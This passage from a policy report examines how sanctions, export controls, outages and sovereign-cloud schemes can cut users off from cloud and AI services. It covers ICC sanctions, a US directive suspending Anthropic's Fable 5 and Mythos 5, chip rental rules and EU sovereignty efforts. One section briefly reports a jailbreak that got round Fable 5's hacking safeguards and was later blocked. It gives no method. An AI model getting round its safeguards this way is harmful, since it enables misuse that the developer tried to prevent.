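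The court can petition the Treasury to remove it from the list, but a petition is unlikely to decide the matter. The State Department's fact sheet, which appears in Tulsa Today's *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2026), says the 180 days are meant to give the court's member countries time to satisfy American concerns, and that the licence can change depending on their progress. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) reports that the organisation and three other groups asked an American court in August to strike down the sanctions programme. Belgium has called for the EU to use its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions. That might force the European subsidiary of an American provider to break either American or EU law.

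Smaller organisations have less time and fewer allies. Autistici/Inventati, an Italian collective, hosted online services for activists. In August 2026 the United States declared it a terrorist organisation, though Italy had not. PayPal suspended the collective's account, and the collective lost its web domain and its Italian bank account. It announced its closure within days. The Treasury issued a licence for this case too, but it covered only the winding down of dealings with the collective (OFAC, *Counter Terrorism Designations; Issuance of Counter Terrorism General License*, 2026).

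### An Indian refinery and a European law

European as well as American sanctions can interrupt cloud services. On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49.13% owned by Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. Within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other office software. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that no American or Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored all the services shortly before the hearing and said it was discussing continued service with the EU.

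Christakis found no public evidence that the EU had ordered Microsoft to cut off or reconnect Nayara. EU sanctions bind companies in the EU, including subsidiaries of American ones, and bar them from supplying "economic resources" to a sanctioned firm. Under the European Commission's guidance, services can count as economic resources. Microsoft's European staff and machines may help run services for customers elsewhere. Christakis thinks Microsoft probably found it safest to stop everything first and then work out what it could lawfully provide.

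Other companies have done the same. In October 2019 Adobe announced that it would cut off Venezuela to comply with an American order, but within weeks it had a licence to continue. In 2022, after the United States and Britain sanctioned Alfa Bank, the Russian parent of Amsterdam Trade Bank, other banks blocked Amsterdam Trade Bank's accounts and many of its technology suppliers said they could no longer serve it. It went bankrupt even though it was still solvent and the EU had not sanctioned it. A licence or court ruling can come too late to save a customer that has been cut off.

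### The order against two AI models

Unlike sanctions, which usually name a customer, an export control order can name a product. In early June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards that limited its use for hacking. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 itself only to selected companies and governments, which used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos models. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).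 Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign nationals from other users in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The letter did not explain the danger in any detail. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards. The company said the method had revealed only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government gave outsiders little information to check either side's account. Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had discovered the method. Anthropic later added a safeguard to block it, so the weakness was real, even if the company was right that it was minor.

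On 26 June Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted American organisations. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also gave some government partners more early access to its models.

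The two sides settled the matter in 18 days without a court ruling. American law exempts most export control decisions from the usual rules for challenging a government agency in court, so a company's best hope is often to negotiate, and its customers take no part in those talks. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said the process should be fair, transparent and set out in law.

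The order cut off Fable 5 in every country at once, without affecting any data centre. A company in Frankfurt lost access at the same time as companies in Ohio, regardless of where the servers handling its requests were located. Customers who rented bare machines kept them, along with their own software and data. For users of a hosted model, the important questions are therefore who develops it and which government can give that developer orders. The Kenyan hospital would have kept its own tuned model, but if its doctors had relied on Fable 5, they would have lost it that evening.

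A hosted model is easier to replace than a cloud provider, so losing one model does less harm than losing a cloud, as long as good alternatives remain. A customer could send the same requests to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 or to a competitor's model, probably with somewhat worse results, while moving to a new cloud can take months. But the same government could restrict several American developers at once, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request.

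Companies may also lose access to a model they didn't know they were using. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that sales software or a coding tool may send requests to a restricted model in the background. A foreign employee who uses the tool could then put the company in breach. The firm calls the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular advanced model, whereas export controls on chips are well established.

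### When the provider decides

In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls recorded through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms forbid that use. Microsoft had previously said its reviews found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but it opened a new review after the report.

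Seven weeks after the article appeared, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence for parts of it, including the unit's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. No government ordered the cut-off, and no court reviewed it.

Microsoft reached its decision by checking its own accounts, documents and messages, without reading the unit's files. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information the company could not get. A provider that respects its customers' privacy will therefore miss many breaches of its terms unless someone reports them. A customer can also switch providers. The Guardian reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud.

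### Failures and attacks

Ordinary faults cut off far more customers than governments do. On 20 October 2025, two automated processes at Amazon interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a widely used database in its Northern Virginia region. Programs could no longer find the database, and other Amazon services that depend on it began to fail. Engineers restored the address within about three hours, but full recovery took around 15. The fault disrupted Snapchat, Signal, the British tax authority's website and many other services. Nine days later, a faulty change to Azure's system for directing web traffic disrupted services for more than eight hours, and the Scottish Parliament had to postpone votes.

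Liam Byrne, who chairs the British committee that questioned Milward, raised the same dependence as a security risk, saying that cloud services running in Virginia had become critical to parts of the British state and economy. A deliberate shutdown there would disrupt the same British services as an accidental failure. Milward answered that companies should build more data centres in Britain. That would help with distant faults, but it would not protect Britain if a cloud company's head office were ordered to cut off service.

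Data centres can also be attacked. On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones struck two of Amazon's data centre sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a site in Bahrain. Amazon builds each region from several separate groups of data centres so that customers' services can keep running if one fails. In the Emirates, two of the three groups were down at the same time. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world. That is hard for an organisation whose government requires it to keep data in the country, unless it already has permission to keep a copy abroad, as Estonia does for its registers.

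After an ordinary outage, customers usually get a credit on their cloud bill, but it seldom comes close to covering their losses. A backup they have tested protects them better. The South Korean civil servants who lost their files in the Daejeon fire had no such backup.

### Could the United States cut off an ally?

Some European politicians fear a "kill switch", meaning a US order that would make Amazon, Google and Microsoft stop serving a whole country. The three companies have about 70% of Europe's cloud market. The US president would probably have the legal power to give such an order, because the emergency law behind the ICC sanctions lets the government block dealings with foreign countries as well as with people and organisations.

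Nothing like this has happened to an American ally. Christakis describes orders to suspend core digital services as rare and very narrow. Even when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American cloud companies began by refusing new customers and stopping new sales. In July 2026, Rubio reportedly told American diplomats to push back against talk of a kill switch. He could have political reasons for doing so, but the Treasury's handling of the ICC supports his position. On the same day it set out to cripple the court, it licensed the cloud services that kept the court online.

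A general cut-off would be expensive for the United States. Britain spends £10.5 billion a year on cloud services. If Amazon and Microsoft's share of that spending matches their share of the infrastructure market, cutting Britain off would lose them £6 billion to £8 billion a year. They would lose more from customers in other countries, who would have good reason to leave in case they were cut off next. Milward also told MPs that Microsoft's data centres in Britain are "not on wheels", and the company has announced about £23 billion of further investment there. A British government that had lost its cloud services could seize the data centres, though it would struggle to run them without Microsoft's software and engineers.

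Milward argued that the United States has little reason to cut off an ally that buys so much of its technology. Byrne replied that the Americans had been threatening to invade Greenland. The main disagreement is whether economic interest still restrains the White House. President Trump had threatened tariffs on eight NATO allies over Greenland that January and then backed down, so he was at least willing to threaten something costly to both sides. A threat to suspend cloud services could also win concessions without being carried out.

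A general cut-off of an allied country looks very unlikely. Narrower measures are much more likely, because the United States has already used them against judges, a court, a hosting collective and the foreign users of two AI models. Sanctions on a few ministers or one agency would cost American companies almost nothing, but could do serious harm if suppliers cut off more services than the law required.

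### What the providers promise

In April 2025 Microsoft promised to fight in court any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. According to ITPro's *Microsoft says it'll protect EU cloud customers from shutdown demands*, the company also said an all-European board would oversee its European data centres. It offered to write its promise to resist into binding contracts with European governments and the Commission. If it lost in court, European partners would keep the services running, The Stack reports, and Microsoft said it would keep a backup copy of its code in Switzerland for them to use. Amazon has designed a separate European cloud to keep working if it loses its connection to the rest of the world, and Google and Oracle sell versions of their clouds that need no outside connection.

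A company that promises to contest an order may still comply with it. Anthropic complied with the June directive the same day, even though it thought the directive was a mistake. Microsoft would probably have to comply with an order too unless a judge quickly suspended it, and a customer could lose service while the case was argued. The arrangements with European partners matter more than a promise to contest, because they would let someone outside American jurisdiction run the service.

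It is unclear how well such an arrangement would work. The partner would need trained staff, the encryption keys and continuing security updates, and it would have to take over within hours to match the speed of an American order. Milward told MPs that a product called Azure Local can run without a connection for a time, but only for certain kinds of work. Large AI models are among the hardest services to keep running this way, because they need many scarce chips and a provider may not be free to hand over another company's model. For example, a partner that took over Microsoft's data centre might have no right to run OpenAI's latest model there.

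## Governments that decide who may rent computing power

The cut-offs described so far took a service away from customers who already had it. Governments can also decide beforehand who may have advanced computing power. The United States has gone furthest, because it claims authority over American chips wherever they are. For years it mainly regulated companies that bought chips, and in November 2026 it extended the rules to some companies that rent them.

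### How the chip controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods, software and technology that require a licence to export to certain places. It added advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the controls a year later. Whether a chip is on the list depends mainly on its "total processing performance", which is its peak speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 15,832. The main threshold is 4,800, which even the A100 from 2020 exceeds.

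Before November, exporters needed a licence to send such chips to about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the chips were going. For example, an exporter needed a licence to send H100s to Alibaba for a data centre in Frankfurt.

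In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export certain chips to China and began to judge each application individually, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters must certify, among other things, that American customers have enough of the same chip. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May BIS had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to Tencent, but none had shipped. Nvidia has since stopped selling China the H200, the best chip it was licensed to sell there.

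### Why renting was not an export

Under US regulations, an export happens when an item leaves the country or someone releases controlled technology to a foreigner, and renting out a chip through the cloud does not move the chip. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) traces the Bureau of Industry and Security's position on cloud computing to three advisory opinions. In 2009 the agency wrote that a company supplying computing capacity is not the exporter of what a customer makes with it. In 2011 it added that the provider needs no licence for foreign technicians who could see that customer's controlled data. In 2014 it decided that using software in the cloud, without downloading it, is not an export of the software.

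These opinions made sense for online office software, and BIS wrote them before anyone was training large language models on rented chips. After the chip controls took effect, a Chinese developer that couldn't buy an H100 could rent one in Malaysia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Smugglers probably moved some of those chips to China, but data centres in the region also rented many to Chinese customers.

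Nobody knows exactly how many AI chips Chinese companies rent. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the American think tank IAPS, cites reports of 670,000 H100-equivalents and estimates that this would raise China's supply by about 60%. That implies a supply of about 1.1 million without renting, which is roughly consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute. Even with the rented chips, all of China's developers together would have about as much compute as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

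### The Remote Access Security Act

On 12 January 2026, the US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would give the Bureau of Industry and Security authority over rented computing power. An earlier version had stalled in the Senate in 2024. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under American export jurisdiction through a network, such as the internet or a cloud service, from a place other than where the item is. The use must be at least negligent, and the commerce secretary must have determined that it could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy.

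The bill would not itself forbid anyone to rent a chip. It adds remote access to the activities that BIS can regulate under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and BIS would then have to write rules on which chips, customers and uses need a licence. A Senate bill, S. 3519, would give it much less room:

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Which items | Anything under American export jurisdiction | Only items on BIS's control list |
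| Whose access | Any foreign person's | That of governments, companies and people under the jurisdiction of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Which services | Any network connection, apparently including finished software | Only rented infrastructure |

The Kenyan hospital's two-week use of chips in Frankfurt would count as remote access under the House bill if the secretary judged that it posed a serious risk. The Senate bill would not cover the hospital, whatever the secretary thought.

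IAPS considers the Senate bill too narrow, because a Chinese company barred from renting bare chips could train the same model on a managed platform. It recommends that the bill cover such platforms too. Covering finished software as well would give BIS clear authority over access to American AI models. BIS lacked that authority, or at least had not established it, when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June.

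Neither bill had become law by early December, but similar restrictions may pass as part of the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders have agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act to that bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The act includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres. It would also ban sales of the best chips to China, for at least 18 months according to Eastland, or permanently according to a November draft described by Lau and colleagues. People involved in the talks expected the final text within days.

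### The rule that BIS wrote in the meantime

BIS did not wait for Congress to restrict the renting of computing power. It released a rule on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. The agency still licenses only the movement of chips, but a licence now depends on who will use them. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text.

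Suppose a Norwegian company orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese start-up. The limit is a total processing performance of 12 million, combined across all customers with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau and the other embargoed countries. According to National Law Review, that equals 758 H100s or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s. The start-up's 1,000 chips total 15.8 million, so whoever ships the order needs a licence. Splitting the chips between two sites doesn't avoid this requirement if a network lets the sites work as one.

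The seller has to obtain the data centre's customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the prohibited use. If the Norwegian company bought the chips for local customers and signed the Chinese start-up a year later, the company itself would need a licence. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

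BIS exempted systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops. It also began requiring licences for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of smuggling. Exports to American-owned companies in those countries don't need a licence if the exporter files reports. An American hyperscaler can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can.

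The most disputed part is how the rules apply to past deals. BIS now holds that since 2023 its rules have covered data centres where a Chinese customer uses more than half the computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the agency advises companies that read the rules differently to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deals contestable. They are hard to reconcile with the years in which the agency let the business grow openly. Nvidia has reportedly told customers that it won't sell to anyone who rents more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

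The rule covers exports and data centres abroad, so its text doesn't stop a Chinese developer from renting chips in Virginia. A law on remote access would add most there. A developer could also avoid the limit by renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. Scattered chips are better suited to serving users than to training one large model, so the limit restricts training more than inference. Even at peak speed, 758 H100s would need about five months to do 10²⁵ operations, the point at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

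### From published tiers to separate deals

The November rule also deleted the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last days, in January 2025, to control which countries could have AI chips. The Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, such as Germany and Japan, could buy almost freely, and embargoed countries such as China could get almost nothing. All other countries, including Poland, Switzerland, India and Kenya, faced a national limit equivalent to about 50,000 H100s over three years, with exceptions for approved operators and for customers buying up to roughly 1,700 chips a year. The rule also controlled exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed models.

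Chip companies and several of the governments in the middle group protested. Most of the rule was to apply from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Kenya is better off as a result, because Cassava now needs no licence to install Nvidia chips there unless it plans to rent hundreds of them to Chinese companies.

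The Gulf states need American permission to buy AI chips, and Washington has negotiated with each of them separately. In 2025 it let Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates buy up to 35,000 each. The Emirates also reaffirmed a promise to match their AI construction at home with investment in American data centres (Mondaq, *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*, 2026).

In July 2026 BIS moved the Emirates into the group of America's closest export control partners, citing their help in the war with Iran. It kept the licence requirement for AI chips but exempted the Emirati government and a list of approved companies. Eight of those are American, including Microsoft and OpenAI. The other two are G42, the Emirates' leading AI company, and its cloud arm Core42. Their approval runs out on 6 April 2027 unless they become "U.S. companies" or win a renewal.

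BIS did not explain what becoming an American company would involve. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export control specialists had never seen such a condition and didn't know whether G42 could just incorporate in an American state or would have to sell a majority of its shares. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to keep the approval without restructuring the company. She may well be right, but G42 has to plan a five-gigawatt campus without knowing whether it will have to restructure.

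Qatar got more chips on similar terms. On 23 November the United States approved 300,000 for it, of which up to 200,000 will go into data centres that American companies own, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, that would be six times the country limit in the Biden rule. The old limits were crude, but governments could plan around them. Under the new system, a country's supply depends on what it can offer Washington, and the terms can change. Three days before the Qatar approval, President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026). Such a tax could affect the American-owned data centres due to receive up to two-thirds of Qatar's chips.

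### Cloud providers as intermediaries

Export controls decide who gets the chips. A second idea is to make the companies that rent them out help to enforce rules on what customers do. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI policy, and colleagues set it out in 2024 in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They gave cloud providers four roles:

- As securers, providers would protect customers' models and data from theft, as well as their own buildings and networks.
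- As record keepers, they would note who rents large amounts of compute and how much each customer uses, and report some of this to governments.
- As verifiers, they would check that customers are who they claim to be and that a large training run meets whatever the law requires, for instance that the developer has registered it.
- As enforcers, they would refuse, limit or suspend customers who break the rules.

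Much of the record keeping would need no new technology. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that providers already log chip-hours, power use and network traffic to bill customers and catch fraud, which doesn't require reading customers' files. Providers can also use this data to guess whether a job is AI training. In tests, software did so with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model.

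That figure overstates how well the method would work in practice. If ten of every thousand jobs were training runs that a regulator wanted to know about, and the software were right 95% of the time for every kind of job, it would catch nine or ten of them. It would also flag about 50 other jobs, so five in six alarms would be false. The customers in the tests also weren't trying to hide anything. A developer that wanted to avoid notice could disguise its work or divide it among providers so that none of them saw all of it.

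The United States began to write some of these duties into law in October 2023, when President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report when one trained a very powerful model. Under the rule the department proposed in January 2024, the Kenyan hospital would have had to give its name, address, payment details and the internet addresses it used. The department had not completed the rule when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

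The November 2026 rule revived customer checks in a narrower form. Data centres outside the United States must check whether customers have owners from China or other embargoed countries, but not what the customers are building. The checks start at 758 H100s, whereas Biden's order required owners to report computing clusters only above 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s.

The AI Act instead puts its duties on developers who train models above the threshold. Ansari notes that the EU relies on developers' own figures for the compute they used and cannot independently check them. Cloud providers' records could provide a check. Malaysia seems to be moving in this direction. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

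### Is it wise to regulate through compute?

The case for controlling who may rent computing power rests on the physical nature of chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry and colleagues argue that regulators can detect, withhold and count compute more easily than data or algorithms. A dataset can leave the country on a disk, but a hundred thousand chips need a building and a power station's worth of electricity. So few companies make and run these chips that a government can reach most of the world's supply by regulating a handful of companies. Nvidia said on 30 November that its neocloud customers outside the United States would have to install software that can report where its chips are, a requirement that would have taken longer to impose by treaty.

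It is harder to establish whether the controls slow dangerous uses. BIS wants to keep China from training models that could help to build weapons or mount cyberattacks. Losing up to 670,000 rented chips would be a serious setback for Chinese developers, but it would probably delay them more than stop them, since they still have their own chips, smuggled chips and increasingly efficient training methods. Enforcement has also been slow. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, for suspected smuggling, and the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department did not blacklist the company until 23 November 2026. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

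A company's headquarters is only a rough guide to how dangerous its work is. Under the November rule, a data centre in Norway would need a licence to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese medical company studying scans, but a reckless developer from a country that isn't under embargo could rent 80,000 without one. BIS alone decides whether to grant the licence.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this danger, warning that badly designed controls could invade privacy, damage economies and concentrate power. They advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone, review the controls regularly and build in procedural safeguards. The limit of 758 H100s spares nearly all university research. The American system does worse on safeguards. A few officials can change it within days, and Congress learned which Chinese companies had been approved to buy chips only when a committee chairman released the records.

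Giving cloud providers more duties would also add to the power of a few companies. The FTC found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had learned a good deal about the developers they had invested in. As verifiers, they would have a legal reason to watch every large customer, including their competitors. Heim and colleagues want providers to use only information that isn't confidential. That would help, but knowing the size and timing of a rival's training run is valuable even without access to its files.

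American chip companies and their allies warn that controls drive customers to China. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions. He says foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised the fact. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

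The satellite precedent is a fair warning, but the Huawei figure is weaker evidence than it looks. All of those chips went to customers in China, which would want its own suppliers even if Washington dropped every control. The figure doesn't show that buyers in Brazil or Malaysia are switching. They currently have few alternatives, because no competitor matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training and AMD's chips need the same American licences. But the new rule does give them a motive to switch, since a Malaysian data centre that used Huawei chips could rent them to Chinese customers without meeting BIS's conditions on American ones. The former congressman's argument will become much stronger if Huawei can make enough chips to export in quantity.

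### What countries without data centres can do

Most countries are on neither side of these decisions. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that a state with no AI chips on its territory can still regulate AI if it has authority over the developers, as the United States does, or a market that developers don't want to lose, as the EU does. Kenya has few large developers and a small market, so a strict law there might lead a provider to stop serving Kenyans.

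The Kenyan government can do more through its own institutions. It could require public hospitals' contracts for computing power to include terms such as notice before a suspension and the right to take the tuned model away. Its data protection regulator can already suspend data transfers to countries it doesn't trust. The government could also accept only models whose developers meet the EU's requirements, which would let it benefit from European inspectors without paying for them. If it acted together with other African states, providers would be slower to abandon their combined market.

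An international agreement would give such countries a say in the rules. Some researchers have proposed an AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would check what large data centres are doing. Ansari thinks the hardware it would need most, such as chips that reliably count their own operations, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then chip production may be less concentrated, so more governments and companies would have to agree to a scheme that today would depend mainly on the United States and a few chip makers.

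## Sovereign clouds and what they change

Governments can also choose the clouds their own offices use, or set rules for them. Many now want a sovereign cloud, but vendors use the label for very different products.

### Four designs

A foreign provider's local region with some extra controls is the type of sovereign cloud that changes least. Microsoft's version lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud and withdraw access at any time, but Microsoft still owns and runs the machines. Microsoft and AWS have both promised to fight suspension orders in court, and Stanford HAI notes that both would compensate customers if they disclosed customer data in breach of the GDPR. They would probably not need to make these promises if the controls took them out of American jurisdiction.

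A provider can go further by running the cloud through a local subsidiary with local staff. AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026 and keeps it separate from the rest of its network. Only EU residents operate it, and AWS plans to restrict this to EU citizens. AWS still owns it through German companies.

In the next design, a local company runs a foreign provider's software. S3NS, majority-owned by the French defence and electronics group Thales, runs Google's cloud software in France. Bleu, a joint venture of the French companies Orange and Capgemini, does the same with Microsoft's. In both cases, the French company decides who can log in to the machines, which run software written by the American company.

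Wholly local providers, such as OVHcloud and Scaleway in France and StackIT in Germany, are locally owned, own their data centres and build mostly on open-source software.

| Design | Foreign order for data | Forced stop of service | End of software updates or chip supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local region of a foreign provider | The provider must comply, but the files are unreadable if only the customer has the keys | The provider can stop the service at once | No protection, because the provider is also the supplier |
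| Local subsidiary with local staff | The parent may have to comply if a court finds that it controls the data | Local staff could keep the service running, against their owner's wishes | Service continues for a time without fixes or new chips |
| Foreign software run by a local company | The software company should have little to hand over | The local company can keep the service running | Service continues for a time without fixes or new chips |
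| Wholly local provider | It must comply only if the foreign court has power over it | A foreign government has to work through the provider's banks or suppliers | It can repair open-source software itself but gets no new chips |

AWS's European Sovereign Cloud is the hardest to assess for exposure to foreign data orders. AWS owns the German companies outright, so an American judge might find that AWS has a legal right to their files, even if no one at its Seattle headquarters can retrieve them. Stanford HAI considers the cloud's legal protection narrower than that of the French partnerships. The partnerships' protection is also limited, because Thales does a lot of business in the United States, and American courts have power over some foreign companies that do. The Canadian order to OVHcloud shows that a wholly European provider can face the same problem.

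Local operators help most when a foreign provider is forced to stop service, since their staff can keep the machines running. But a local provider that fears losing its own banks or suppliers may still drop a customer under American sanctions, as a Dutch card issuer did with a judge of the International Criminal Court.

Software updates matter because attackers keep finding new flaws. If the US government forbade Google to supply S3NS, the French machines would keep running, but each newly discovered flaw would stay open until Thales's engineers fixed it themselves, in a very large body of code that another company wrote. The service might stay safe for weeks or months, so customers would have time to move elsewhere but probably could not keep using it long term.

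Providers also sell disconnected clouds, which run in the customer's building without a link to the provider's network or, in some cases, to the internet. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are the main customers. Disconnection protects well against a remote shutdown, but staff have to bring in every update by hand. Stanford HAI reports doubts about how isolated some of these systems are.

These European products are sovereign only for Europeans. If the Kenyan hospital moved its training from the American provider in Frankfurt to S3NS, it would swap one foreign operator for another. The hospital might prefer French law to American law, but Kenya would have no more control than before.

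### The chips and models they lack

None of the four designs removes the dependence on foreign chips. Stanford HAI reviewed smaller companies around the world that sell sovereign AI products and found that all of them depended on foreign suppliers for something important, such as Nvidia's chip designs, a Microsoft partnership or another country's models. American export controls on Nvidia's chips long delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. The French company SiPearl designs processors for European supercomputers, but its first is a general-purpose processor that can't replace Nvidia's AI chips.

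Cutting off chip supplies would take effect more slowly than cutting off cloud service. Owners often expect AI chips to last about six years, so a local provider could keep serving its existing customers while its capacity gradually fell behind. It would still need Nvidia's driver software, which only Nvidia can fully maintain.

European providers have few chips and run only six of the regions in the Oxford census. Deutsche Telekom's industrial AI cloud with Nvidia was planned for about 10,000 GPUs. Even if all were Blackwell chips, they would amount to roughly 2% of Colossus 2.

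Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* warns that strict sovereignty rules could push public bodies towards providers that can't support serious AI work. This matters less for an agency that wants to tune an open-weight model on its own records, as the hospital does, because it may need only eight chips, and several European providers can rent it those. But none of them has enough chips for a government that wants to train a model to compete with OpenAI's.

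Sovereign clouds also leave a gap in control over models. American companies develop the strongest closed models, and customers can use them only on the developers' terms. OpenAI offers local hosting and adapts its models to local languages, but it doesn't let governments retrain the models independently. Under the June order against Anthropic's Fable 5, a French ministry would probably have lost access to the model even if it had been running on French-controlled machines in Paris.

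Open-weight models avoid this problem. France's Mistral publishes some of its models, and Nvidia publishes a family called Nemotron. But according to Stanford HAI, companies that adapt AI to a local language still mostly start from American open-weight models, whose developers could stop publishing new ones.

### Gaia-X, SecNumCloud and the April contracts

European governments have tried for years to agree on which clouds count as sovereign. Germany and France launched Gaia-X in 2019 as a plan to link European providers into a network that could compete with the hyperscalers. It became an association that writes standards, and American and Chinese cloud companies joined it. Its chief executive later acknowledged that it had never had a common definition of digital sovereignty, according to Raconteur. Gaia-X didn't cause the fall in European providers' share of the EU cloud market, from 29%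 in 2017 to 15% in 2022, but it didn't stop it.

Gaia-X still exists and now awards cloud services a label with three levels. It has published a first catalogue of labelled services with CISPE, a trade body for European cloud providers, which has committed to deliver up to 3,000 services that meet the standards. Buyers can use the catalogue to compare services, but it falls far short of the original ambition.

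France had a clearer definition. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards the SecNumCloud certificate after a long list of technical checks. Since 2022 the certificate has also required protection against non-European law. Providers must keep data in the EU. A single non-EU shareholder may hold at most 24% of the company, and all non-EU shareholders together at most 39%. These limits exclude the AWS subsidiaries in Germany but allow S3NS, since the certificate doesn't require the software to be European.

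S3NS has now obtained the certificate, Berro and Ersen report in *Europe's cloud sovereignty push gains ground, but US hyperscalers remain dominant*. It is also part of the European Commission's own purchase of sovereign cloud services, so the Commission has accepted a service that runs on Google's software as sovereign enough for some of its work. In April 2026 the Commission awarded four contracts, worth up to €180 million over six years, to StackIT, Scaleway and two groups led by the telecoms companies Post Telecom of Luxembourg and Proximus of Belgium.

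The contracts are small, worth at most €30 million a year, and the whole six-year sum would cover about two days of Anthropic's payments to SpaceX at their full rate. They matter more as a test of whether a large public buyer can do without the hyperscalers. The Dutch government has since signed a framework agreement with StackIT, and Denmark's state railway operator and Germany's public broadcasters have added sovereignty requirements to their purchases.

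### The four levels of the EU bill

On 3 June 2026 the Commission sent the Cloud and AI Development Act to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The bill also aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. Its most disputed part would require nearly every public body in the EU to buy cloud services that meet one of four "Union assurance levels". The European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set out the criteria:

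| Level | Main requirements | Who checks | Rough share of public purchasing |
|---|---|---|---|
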